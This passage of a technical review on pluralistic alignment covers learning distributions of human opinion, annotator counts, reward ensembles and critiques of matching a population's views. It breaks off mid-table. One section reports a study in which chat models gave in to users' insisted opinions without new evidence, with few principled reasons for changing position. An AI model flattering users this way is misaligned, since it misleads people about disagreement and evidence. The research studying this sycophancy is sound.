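Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. However, averaging each response's ratings into one number did about as well as keeping them all, so the experiment is better evidence against majority voting than for keeping a distribution. The amount of data also differed between methods, since requiring unanimity discards about 85% of the responses.

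The researchers also did not test whether any model's behavior matched the share of raters who held each opinion. They counted lower toxicity as success regardless of how the raters' opinions were spread, and they generated responses deterministically, so each model gave a single answer to each prompt.

### Survey answers and new questions

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested whether a model's answer probabilities match the share of people who chose each answer, using 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. On one question, about what priority the government should give to education spending, 53.8% of people answered "a top priority", 34.0% "important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". Jo fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to give each question's answer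 letters these shares as probabilities.

Fine-tuning reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Spreading out all of the original model's predictions by the same amount reduced it only to 0.17, so the model had learned something about particular questions. Training on one topic also improved predictions on nearly every other topic, with the largest gains between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions.

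These results show that a small model can learn answer shares and apply them to new questions. Jo did not train a model on majority answers for comparison, so we cannot tell from these results whether soft labels work better. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on a much larger collection of surveys could also predict distributions for groups and survey series missing from the training data.

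Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read", each answered by 100 people. On new questions, the total variation distance fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. The model fine-tuned on these questions also cut off about a third of its short stories and left the punchlines out of jokes, perhaps because it had learned to give very short answers. The model trained on surveys kept these abilities but did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

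In another experiment, models trained on a mixture of two groups' answers exaggerated the larger group's share. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used Pew questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on data in which one group's answers made up anywhere from 0% to 100%. On questions covered by the training data, every training method produced this exaggeration, even when the researchers measured the models' full answer probabilities instead of their top answers.

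It is unsurprising that direct preference optimization exaggerates the majority's share, since a small $\beta$ turns a modest lead into near certainty. The exaggeration is more surprising in supervised fine-tuning, where expected loss is lowest when the model's shares match the true ones. A large model trained on a few hundred questions may never reach that minimum, so developers need to check the shares after training. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration.

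### Does reasoning help a model predict disagreement?

Collecting many labels per item is expensive, so a developer might ask a language model to estimate how people would disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot responses. The study compared DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, at sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

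On items that had clearly divided the annotators, the reasoning models came closer to the true shares than the chat models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Results were mixed on randomly chosen items. Asking the chat models to think step by step improved their estimates in about 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was not the problem. The researchers read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model differed and found that the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the annotation guidelines the same way. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

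Predicting shares and predicting the majority were also different skills. Models estimated shares better when they stated a percentage directly than when the researchers sampled ten answers and counted them, but sampling worked better for predicting the majority label.

Small models fine-tuned on human labels often predict disagreement better than the much larger language models. On randomly chosen hate speech items, the better of the two small models had a correlation of 0.55 between predicted and actual disagreement, against 0.46 for the best language model. For chatbot responses, however, the small models' correlation was close to zero, and the best language model's was 0.23.

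On divisive items, the language models had a larger average error than they would have had by always answering 50%. Ni and colleagues selected items on which between one third and two thirds of annotators gave a positive label, so always answering 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points. The models were off by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the dataset and the type of prompt.

### How many annotators does each item need?

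Even a perfect prediction will differ from the observed shares when few people label each item. If the true share is $p$ and $n$ randomly chosen annotators answer, the observed share has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With a true share of 0.6 and five annotators, the standard error is about 0.22. A model that correctly predicts 60% for many such items still has a mean squared error of 0.048 against the observed shares.

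| Annotators per item | Standard error | Mean squared error of a perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Squared error still ranks models correctly on average, because sampling adds the same amount to every model's score. With five annotators, a model that predicts 100% for these items would score 0.208, with 0.16 coming from its own error and 0.048 from sampling. If each item has $n$ annotators and $n$ is at least two, a developer can estimate the sampling part from the observed share $s$ as $s(1-s)/(n-1)$ and subtract it.

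Measures based on absolute differences have a worse problem, because they can favor a wrong prediction. Suppose 90% of people would call a reply ironic and five people label it, which is about how many labeled each item in the irony dataset. A model that predicts 90% has an average total variation distance of 0.118 from the observed shares, while a model that predicts 100% has an average distance of 0.100. All five annotators usually agree, so the overconfident prediction often matches the observed shares exactly. Wasserstein distance on a rating scale has the same flaw. The LeWiDi organizers replaced cross-entropy with these distances because they considered some of its properties counterintuitive, but cross-entropy does favor the true shares on average, however few annotators there are.

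Training needs fewer labels per item than testing does, because a model learns from many items and their sampling errors partly cancel out. Kohli trained models on random subsets of ChaosNLI's annotators and measured how much they kept of the improvement that comes from using all 100 annotators' labels instead of the majority label.

| Annotators per training item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in predicting which items divide people |
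|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few annotators are enough to estimate the most common answer's share, which largely determines the divergence. Recognizing divisive items takes more annotators because it also depends on the rarer answers. The pattern was similar for a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Kohli decided when to stop training using all 100 annotators' labels on separate items.

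*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that about 20 annotators per item are enough to estimate how polarized opinions are, with little gain beyond that. But estimating the share of people who would give a particular answer to one item, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, takes 96 annotators if the true share is 0.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work showing that, on a fixed budget, labeling more items can be better than relabeling the same ones, at least for some kinds of comparison. A developer could therefore collect five to ten labels on each of many training items and use panels of 50 to 100 people for a smaller test set.

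## Can a distribution of values be learned from anonymous comparisons?

For open-ended responses, a developer usually has to estimate the target distribution from comparisons alone. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically do not record who made each comparison, so the feedback may amount to a single binary answer per person. Such answers do not determine what share of people hold each view, even if the number of people is unlimited.

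### Two populations with the same comparisons

Suppose a second group of a hundred annotators ranks the three responses differently from the first.

| Order | Original annotators | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45 | 25 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 35 | 15 |

In both groups, 45 people prefer A to B, 45 prefer A to C and 65 prefer B to C. But the first-choice shares are 45% for A, 20% for B and 35% for C in the original group, and 35%, 40% and 25% in the second. B is the least common first choice in the original group and the most common in the second. A developer who collects one comparison per person gets the same data from both groups. More annotators would reduce sampling error but would not remove this ambiguity.

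The comparisons contain too few numbers to determine what share of people hold each ranking. Three responses have six possible orders, so describing a population takes five numbers (the sixth share follows from the others), but the comparisons supply only three. In the example, 55 of the 100 people prefer B to A and 65 prefer B to C, so between 20 and 55 people rank B first, and any number in that range fits the data. With ten responses, there are 45 comparisons and more than 3.6 million possible orders.

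*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves the same point with an extreme case. If half the population holds certain values and the other half holds exactly the opposite ones, every comparison splits 50 to 50. The split would also be even if the two halves disagreed about something else, or if everyone were indifferent.

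### Two answers from the same person

A developer could distinguish the two groups by asking each annotator two questions and recording the two answers together. The share of people who prefer B to both A and C is B's first-choice share, which is 20% in one group and 40% in the other. Someone with consistent preferences who prefers B to A and A to C must have the order B, A, C. Each order can be identified by a pair of answers in this way, so two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution over three responses. Two comparisons per person are not enough for four responses, because describing a population takes 23 numbers, but the six possible comparisons and the 15 pairs of them supply only 21.

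Language models can give far more than four responses, so further progress requires assumptions about how preferences on different prompts are related. Ge and colleagues assume that each person has a linear reward model, with their own weights $\theta$ on a response's features. If $q$ is the first response's features minus the second's, the person prefers the first when $\theta \cdot q \ge 0$.

Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the average $\theta$. Suppose the developer draws $q$ at random from all directions. For a person with weights $\theta$, symmetry gives

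$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta\cdot q \ge 0\}\, q\big] = c\,\theta,$$

where $c$ is a known constant. Averaging over people gives $c$ times the average $\theta$, from which the developer can find the response with the highest average value. The average does not reveal how much people differ, because opposite values cancel out.

Two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of $\theta$, because they determine the population average of every product of weights. For a product of an odd number of weights, such as $\theta_1$ or $\theta_1\theta_2\theta_3$, one answer per person is enough. A product of an even number, such as $\theta_1^2$, splits into two products of an odd number of weights, so two answers from each person determine its average. One answer per person also determines the entire distribution if it records whether the person prefers the first response by more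 than a fixed margin, for almost any margin.

These results assume that values are linear in the features and that the developer can find a pair of responses for any direction $q$. The main proofs also assume that people answer without error, although the result for two comparisons extends to people who choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The version with strong preferences also requires everyone to use the same margin.

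Another assumption is that everyone's weights have the same total length, so everyone cares equally overall. This assumption explains an apparent conflict with Shirali and colleagues, who prove that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward. They let some people care more than others, so the average reward can differ even when the comparisons are the same.

### Choosing among three responses

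A developer can also show some annotators all three responses and ask for their favorite. In the running example, this gives the first-choice shares directly. Combined with the comparisons, these determine the share of people who hold each of the six orders, even if each person answers only one question. With four responses, the shares again can't always be determined. Suppose half of a population has the order A, B, C, D and the other half has B, A, D, C. Whichever responses a developer offers, each is chosen as often as it would be if half had A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D.

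Chidambaram and colleagues show that choices among three are enough if rewards are linear in known features. They rely on a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues from econometrics, where researchers use the same mathematics to study how consumers choose between products. The theorem has four conditions:

- People choose among at least three responses, each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.
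- The distribution of people's weights does not have too many extreme values. Most common distributions satisfy this.
- The responses' features vary freely in every direction around zero.
- The responses that a person sees do not depend on that person's values.

An example shows why the third response helps. For half the population, the reward rises by 2 from A to B and by 2 again from B to C. For the other half, it falls by 2 at each step. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose among all three, A and C get 44% each and B gets 12%, while indifferent people would choose each response a third of the time.

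### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so response times help measure how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate a population's average preference from one anonymous choice per person. It assumes the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence, which drifts at a speed $v$ equal to the difference in value between the two responses. The person chooses one response if the evidence reaches $b$ first and the other if it reaches $-b$ first.

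The chance of choosing the first response is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the model reduces to Bradley–Terry if nobody records the times. With times, Echenique and colleagues derive a function $w_b(t)$ for which the average of

$$z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

estimates the average $v$ without bias. Here $z_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the choice, and $t_i$ is the response time. They estimate $b$ mainly from the fastest answers. As the data grow, the method finds the response with the highest average value, which escapes the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for comparisons alone.

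The method was tested on 98 people who had chosen between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 anonymous choices, its estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 (1 means the same direction) with the average calculated person by person. The Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off at about 0.993, which left little room for improvement.

The theory assumes that everyone is equally cautious (has the same $b$). It could be hard to apply to long responses, where annotators spend much of their time reading. Careless annotators may also answer fastest, which would distort the estimate of $b$. The method estimates only the average preference, so it is more useful for reward averaging than for building a target distribution.

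### Matching the comparisons with several reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the true distribution of values. They look for any set of reward functions that reproduces the comparisons. Such a set, called an ensemble, consists of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to one. Each function votes for the response it scores higher, so the ensemble's share for $y$ over $y'$ is

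$$\hat p(x,y,y') = \sum_{j=1}^k \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')].$$

Let $p^*(x,y,y')$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(x,y,y') - p^*(x,y,y'))^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the expectation is over prompts and over pairs of responses from the starting model. Pairwise calibration is perfect when $\varepsilon = 0$.

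The table gives the calibration error of four ensembles for the original hundred annotators, along with how often each response comes first.

| Ensemble | Calibration error | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B, C, A | 0.176 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 58% B, C, A and 42% A, C, B | 0.002 | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| The original three orders | 0 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| The second group's six orders | 0 | 35% | 40% | 25% |

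The first two rows show the best possible ensembles with one and two members. The two-member ensemble is within 7 percentage points on every comparison, yet it never ranks C first, although 35 annotators do. Its second member uses an order that no annotator holds. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise calibration does not guarantee the right first-choice shares, and that a developer who wants the right shares needs rankings or choices from sets of more than two.

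### How many reward functions are enough?

One reward function per annotator would give perfect calibration, but a developer would have to train and store every one. Halpern and colleagues prove that about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions are enough for a calibration error of $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of annotators or possible responses.

The proof works like an opinion poll. Draw $k$ annotators at random and give each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. On a pair where a share $p^*$ of the population prefers the first response, the expected squared error is

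$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

The expected error over all pairs is therefore at most $1/(4k)$. Some draw must have an error no larger than the average, so an ensemble within this bound exists. A typical error of 10 percentage points ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) requires at most 25 functions, and 5 points requires at most 100. Far fewer may be enough, as the two-member ensemble in the example shows.

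The proof samples from reward functions that nobody observes, so it does not give a way to find the ensemble. A perfectly calibrated ensemble never needs more than $m(m-1)/2+1$ members for $m$ responses, but finding one is NP-hard even for a single prompt with exactly known shares. No efficient method therefore exists unless P = NP.

The difficulty comes from checking whether any population could produce a given set of shares. Some sets are impossible, such as everyone preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Halpern and colleagues show that an efficient way to find calibrated ensembles would make this check efficient too. An efficient check would in turn give an efficient solution to a known NP-hard problem, which is to order the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backward. The result covers only perfect calibration in the worst case, so it does not rule out methods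 that usually get close.

### Removing extreme members

An ensemble could match the shares while including some reward functions that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues measure this by how often a function disagrees with a random annotator on a random pair. For any factor $c \ge 2$, they call a function an outlier if its disagreement is more than $c$ times the lowest achievable level, plus $(c+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They prove that outliers have at most $1/(c-1)$ of the weight in an $\varepsilon$-calibrated ensemble, and that a developer can remove them and still have an error of at most

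$$\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{c-1}\Big)^2.$$

The removal needs no new data, because it compares each function only with the ensemble's own predictions.

The guarantee is informative only when people mostly agree. In the running example, even the order with the least disagreement, B, C, A, disagrees with a random annotator 42% of the time. With $c = 2$, an outlier would have to disagree more than 83% of the time, but no order disagrees more than 58% of the time, so no reward function can count as an outlier. If the lowest achievable disagreement were 5%, $\varepsilon$ were 0.0001 and $c$ were 6, an outlier would be any function that disagrees more than 37% of the time. Removing the outliers could then raise the calibration error to 0.044, a typical error of 21 percentage points.

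### Training the ensemble in stages

To build ensembles in practice, Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each response, using squared error.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the observed share.
3. Train another reward model on these differences, starting from the same language model as before.
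4. Choose new weights for all the reward models to minimize the squared error, then return to step 2.

Suppose the first model agrees with every majority and ranks the three responses B, C, A. It predicts 100% for B over A, C over A and B over C, while the true shares are 55%, 55% and 65%. The differences are −0.45, −0.45 and −0.35. A reward model's predicted probability cannot go below zero, so the second model comes closest to these differences by reversing all three comparisons, which gives the order A, C, B. The best weights are then 58% and 42%. The result is the two-member ensemble in the table, which never ranks C first.

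They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In PersonalLLM, ten existing reward models take the place of human annotators.

| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

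The baseline was the lowest error that any single reward function could achieve by always voting with the majority. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers one response, the squared error of such a vote is the smaller of $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$, or 0.137 for a 63-to-37 split. On unseen prompts, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower error than this baseline on all four datasets. Adding models beyond about six brought little further gain.

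This is a weak baseline because it counts a single reward model's prediction as either 0% or 100%, even though a Bradley–Terry model also predicts a probability for each pair. In the running example, these probabilities are each off by 5 percentage points, so the model's squared error is 0.0025, almost as low as the 0.0022 of the best two-member ensemble. The experiment therefore does not show that an ensemble predicts shares better than an ordinary reward model. One reason to prefer the ensemble is still that each member ranks responses consistently and can be used to train a separate policy. A policy trained on the single model with a small $\beta$ would answer with B almost every time.

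The ensemble members ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts differently, though they differed less on Reddit TL;DR. But the published examples differ more in style than in opinion. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, all five reward models shown favored cautious, neutral answers that differed in length, tone and emphasis. An ensemble like this may represent a preference for short answers better than disagreement about religion.

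### Mixtures of annotator types

If the developer knows which comparisons came from the same person, another option is to assume that annotators belong to a few types and estimate the types from the data. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with expectation–maximization, a standard method for fitting mixtures. It starts with $K$ copies of a language model, one per type, and alternates between two steps:

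- **Expectation.** Calculate the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, given the annotator's choices and the current policies.
- **Maximization.** Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities. Then retrain each policy on everyone's choices, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to its type.

Suppose two types of annotator are equally common, and one annotator has made two choices. The first type's policy gives these choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and the second's gives them 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.72 and 0.20, so the annotator has about a 78% chance of belonging to the first type.

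One test used three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, and a single choice per person. The table shows how often a policy correctly predicted each personality's choices. For the mixtures, it uses the policy that suited each personality best.

| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
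| Mixture, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate policies, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options helped with the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy stayed far below what was possible when the types were known. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it does not guarantee good results from a finite sample.

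In a second test, simulated people from four countries each chose between two answers to 32 survey questions. The mixture's policies separated chosen from rejected answers by wider margins than a single policy did, but average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 73.5% compared with 73.0%. Neither measure tests the estimated share of each type, which a target distribution would need. The method also assumes a small number of distinct types, and its result can depend on its starting point.

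### A mean and a variance for each response

A developer can also keep one reward model but have it predict a distribution of scores for each response, as Zhang and colleagues did to find divisive pairs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced this idea in 2023 as distributional preference learning. Their models represent the distribution either as a mean and a variance or as probabilities for a set of score ranges. They wanted to account for "hidden context", meaning anything that influences annotators' choices but is missing from the data. They also showed that hidden context makes standard reward learning follow the Borda score, the result that Shirali and colleagues extended to direct preference optimization.

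In the version with a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons do not determine these numbers. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean.

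They fix this with two quality thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the values of $\Phi^{-1}$ at the chances that a response passes the lower and the higher threshold, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

If 69% of people place a response above a threshold of 0 and 31% place it above a threshold of 1, its distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 2, so people disagree more about the response.

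In the experiments, however, these judgments came from an existing reward model or an AI judge, not from people. Fang and colleagues took one score per response and compared it with the thresholds. The estimated variance therefore may not reflect how much people disagree. The extra scores also gave the new models information that the baselines lacked.

After training on MultiPref, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that used thresholds from an AI judge picked the better response in 80.4% of pairs on the RewardBench benchmark. A Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7%, and a mean-and-variance model without thresholds scored 73.2%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the model with thresholds scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. In reinforcement learning, policies trained with the thresholds stayed stable, while those trained on the plain mean-and-variance model soon deteriorated.

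The variance was most useful for avoiding risky responses. When Fang and colleagues picked the best of several responses, they got better ones by subtracting a multiple of $s$ from the mean. If $s$ measures disagreement, this favors responses that nobody minds over ones that some people love. A developer also can't tell from each response's variance whether the people who like A are the ones who dislike C, so they can't use it to reconstruct anyone's point of view.

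### Using an ensemble to answer a prompt

Each reward function in an ensemble can represent a whole point of view. A developer trains one policy on each function, then must decide which policy answers a prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe three options, which match the three kinds of pluralism in Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap.

The system can pick a policy at random according to the weights and return its response. This serves distributional pluralism, but the shares of responses users see are only as accurate as the ensemble. If each policy always gives its favorite response, users see B 20% of the time with the original three orders and 40% of the time with the second group's six, even though both sets of orders fit the comparisons equally well.

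The penalty for drift also affects the result. If a second choice is worth 0.2, as before, the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability, and $\beta = 1$, then sampling from the original ensemble gives 36% A, 31% B and 33% C. Halpern and colleagues define calibration by how the reward functions rank responses, which matches what the policies do only when $\beta$ is close to zero. Picking a new policy for every message could also make a chatbot change sides mid-conversation, so a developer might keep the same policy throughout.

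Alternatively, the system can collect a response from every policy and either show them all or combine them into one statement. The weights then matter less, so this approach is safer when a developer has only anonymous comparisons. It still fails if the ensemble lacks a view, as the two-member ensemble lacks C's.

The last option is to let users choose a policy, or to match them to one based on their stated preferences. This doesn't depend on the weights either, but someone has to work out which values each policy reflects, because training on anonymous comparisons produces unlabeled reward functions.

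## When does matching a population misrepresent people?

Suppose a developer overcomes these difficulties and trains a model that answers A 45% of the time, B 20% and C 35%, exactly the first-choice shares of the hundred annotators. Critics argue that such a model can still misrepresent people, and some reject the goal of matching shares altogether.

### Errors that cancel out

A model can match the overall distribution while being wrong about every group, as in the earlier example where it swapped two groups' shares of 80% and 20%. Swapping is only one way to do this. *Population Fidelity* (2026) constructs three models that all reproduce the same overall distribution of answers on a 0-to-10 scale. The population has three equal-sized groups, and the table gives each group's average answer.

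| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Model that gives every group the overall distribution | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model that exaggerates the differences | 3.34 | 5.00 | 6.66 |
| Model that swaps groups 2 and 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The three models are almost equally accurate on average, so an accuracy score would not distinguish them. The exaggerating model also makes the people within each group look too much alike. In the middle group, the standard deviation falls from 1.3 to 0.44.

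A chatbot that samples answers without knowing who is asking gives every group answers from the overall distribution. This is an error when someone uses the chatbot to find out what one group thinks.

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a model simulated some groups of real survey respondents less accurately than others. In May 2020, 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on data from 74 of these people and had it predict the answers of the rest. They then checked whether characteristics such as age and skepticism had the same relationship to the ability to tell true claims from false ones in the simulated respondents as in the real ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best method scored 0.85 overall but only 0.40 among conservatives. Choi and colleagues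 call such gaps suggestive, because some of the groups were small.

A model can also score well overall while leaving out a minority's answer. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% across three answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.10, even though the model assigns no probability to the answer that one person in ten chose.

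These errors are a reason to check groups and rare answers separately, but a developer can still aim to match the population's share of each answer. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions where groups agree in these checks, since a model that produces false differences between groups reinforces stereotypes.

### What one user sees

Even if a model gives each answer in the right proportion for every group, a user who asks once sees only one answer. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Earth is round" 80% of the time, "Earth is flat" 10% of the time and "Not sure" otherwise. One user in ten would read a confident statement that Earth is flat. A single answer could instead report that most people believe Earth is round and that some believe it is flat despite the evidence.

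The problem remains even when no view is mistaken. In the running example, a user who receives response A does not learn that 55 of the 100 annotators rank it last.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, May 2026) took this argument further. Users often state their own opinion, and models trained on human feedback tend to agree with it. Suppose each of the hundred annotators states a view to a model, and the model agrees with all of them. It answers A 45 times, B 20 times and C 35 times, so its shares match the annotators' exactly, but no user has encountered another view. A model that sampled answers in these proportions regardless of the user's opinion would produce the same shares on average, so the totals do not distinguish the two models, even though the second would agree with only about 37 of the hundred users.

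Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that what matters is how a model answers a person who has stated a view. They say the model should make disagreement visible and change its position only for a reason. To test this, they wrote 198 conversations in which a user asks for guidance, reveals an opinion and then insists on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73% of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of the 100 it received. Independent coders found a principled reason for only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's.

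Both are older models, and the test probably overstates the problem. The coders had to choose "capitulation" whenever the reason for a revision was unclear. Also, the user's original claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations, so moving toward it was not always wrong. But the conceptual point does not depend on these percentages.

A model can avoid both sampling and flattery by presenting several views in one answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate responses to questions about 20 divisive issues, such as gun control and immigration. Some responses argued for one side, and others gave each side a short paragraph. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

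| Response | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Presents both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

By a rough estimate from these figures, a model that sampled which side to argue for, choosing each half of the time, would have an average approval of about 0.61 from both groups, well below the balanced response. To please either group more than the balanced response does, it would have to argue for that group's side more than 78% of the time. Participants also gave very low ratings to 4% of balanced responses, compared with 14% of one-sided responses.

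Approval cannot be the only test, however, because a model would get the most approval by arguing for whatever each user already believed. Balance also lowers approval on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people who object to including the other side at all.

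Giving each side equal space can also mislead, because it makes a view that 5% of people hold look as common as one that 95% hold. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. The model would still need the target distribution, but it would report the shares instead of sampling an answer from it.

Some researchers who build target distributions also see limits to mirroring a population. Halpern and colleagues, who introduced pairwise calibration, write that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues. But they add that refusing often makes a system less useful and that seemingly neutral wording can hide a bias.

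### Common opinions that are harmful or false

UNICEF estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A model that matched the world's opinions would give parents this advice in about three answers out of ten. Even if only 1% of people recommend a dangerous home remedy, a model that matches the population will recommend it 10,000 times in a million answers.

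Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, use the figure on physical punishment and others like it to argue that no method of aggregating preferences is an acceptable target. People in rich countries typically underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated. In many countries, majorities reject homosexuality. A distribution that represented every group's opinions more accurately would also reproduce these errors and prejudices more exactly.

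Sorensen and colleagues concede that a distributionally pluralistic model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. They would restrict it to answers within a window of reasonableness. Kazeev and Phan reply that the important moral choices then lie in setting these limits, so developers should state them first and openly. They propose a fixed minimum standard under which the model aims for competence, meaning that its advice achieves the user's goal, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond this standard, the model can adapt to local customs and present different views on questions such as economic growth against conservation.

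The floor handles false claims and dangerous advice well, because evidence can show that a remedy does not work. It is less clear how the floor excludes prejudice. Kazeev and Phan allow pluralism wherever no external benchmark shows one side to be correct and neither side breaks the floor, and they write that views on gender roles have no such benchmark. By that criterion, a model could reproduce sexist opinions in proportion to their frequency, which Kazeev and Phan explicitly oppose. Excluding such opinions requires a further moral premise, such as equal rights. Some of their survey evidence also measures what people think is common, not what they approve of. For example, 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but many of them may deplore it.

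A limit also changes the shares of the remaining answers. The new shares depend on whether the developer rescales them or moves the blocked response's supporters to their second choice, as in the earlier example of a filter that blocks response A. Only moving the supporters takes their rankings into account.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that pluralistic methods still define which views are "in bounds", so someone has to set those limits. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) recommends that developers record which claim they excluded, the rights or safety reason for excluding it, and who decided, and that they offer a way to appeal. Kazeev and Phan also want developers to publish each version of the floor, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. These procedures let outsiders see and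 contest choices that a company could otherwise make in private, though they do not guarantee good limits.

### Annotators are not the public

The figures 45, 20 and 35 describe whoever the developer recruited. Munir and colleagues review research showing, for example, that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and that men judging street safety miss risks that women experience. Workers who depend on the income may also give the answers they think the client wants, because they can lose pay for an unusual answer.

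Survey researchers correct for unbalanced recruitment by reweighting. Each person gets a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 70 of the 100 annotators are under 40 and 30 are older, while the public is split evenly between the two groups.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Prefer C |
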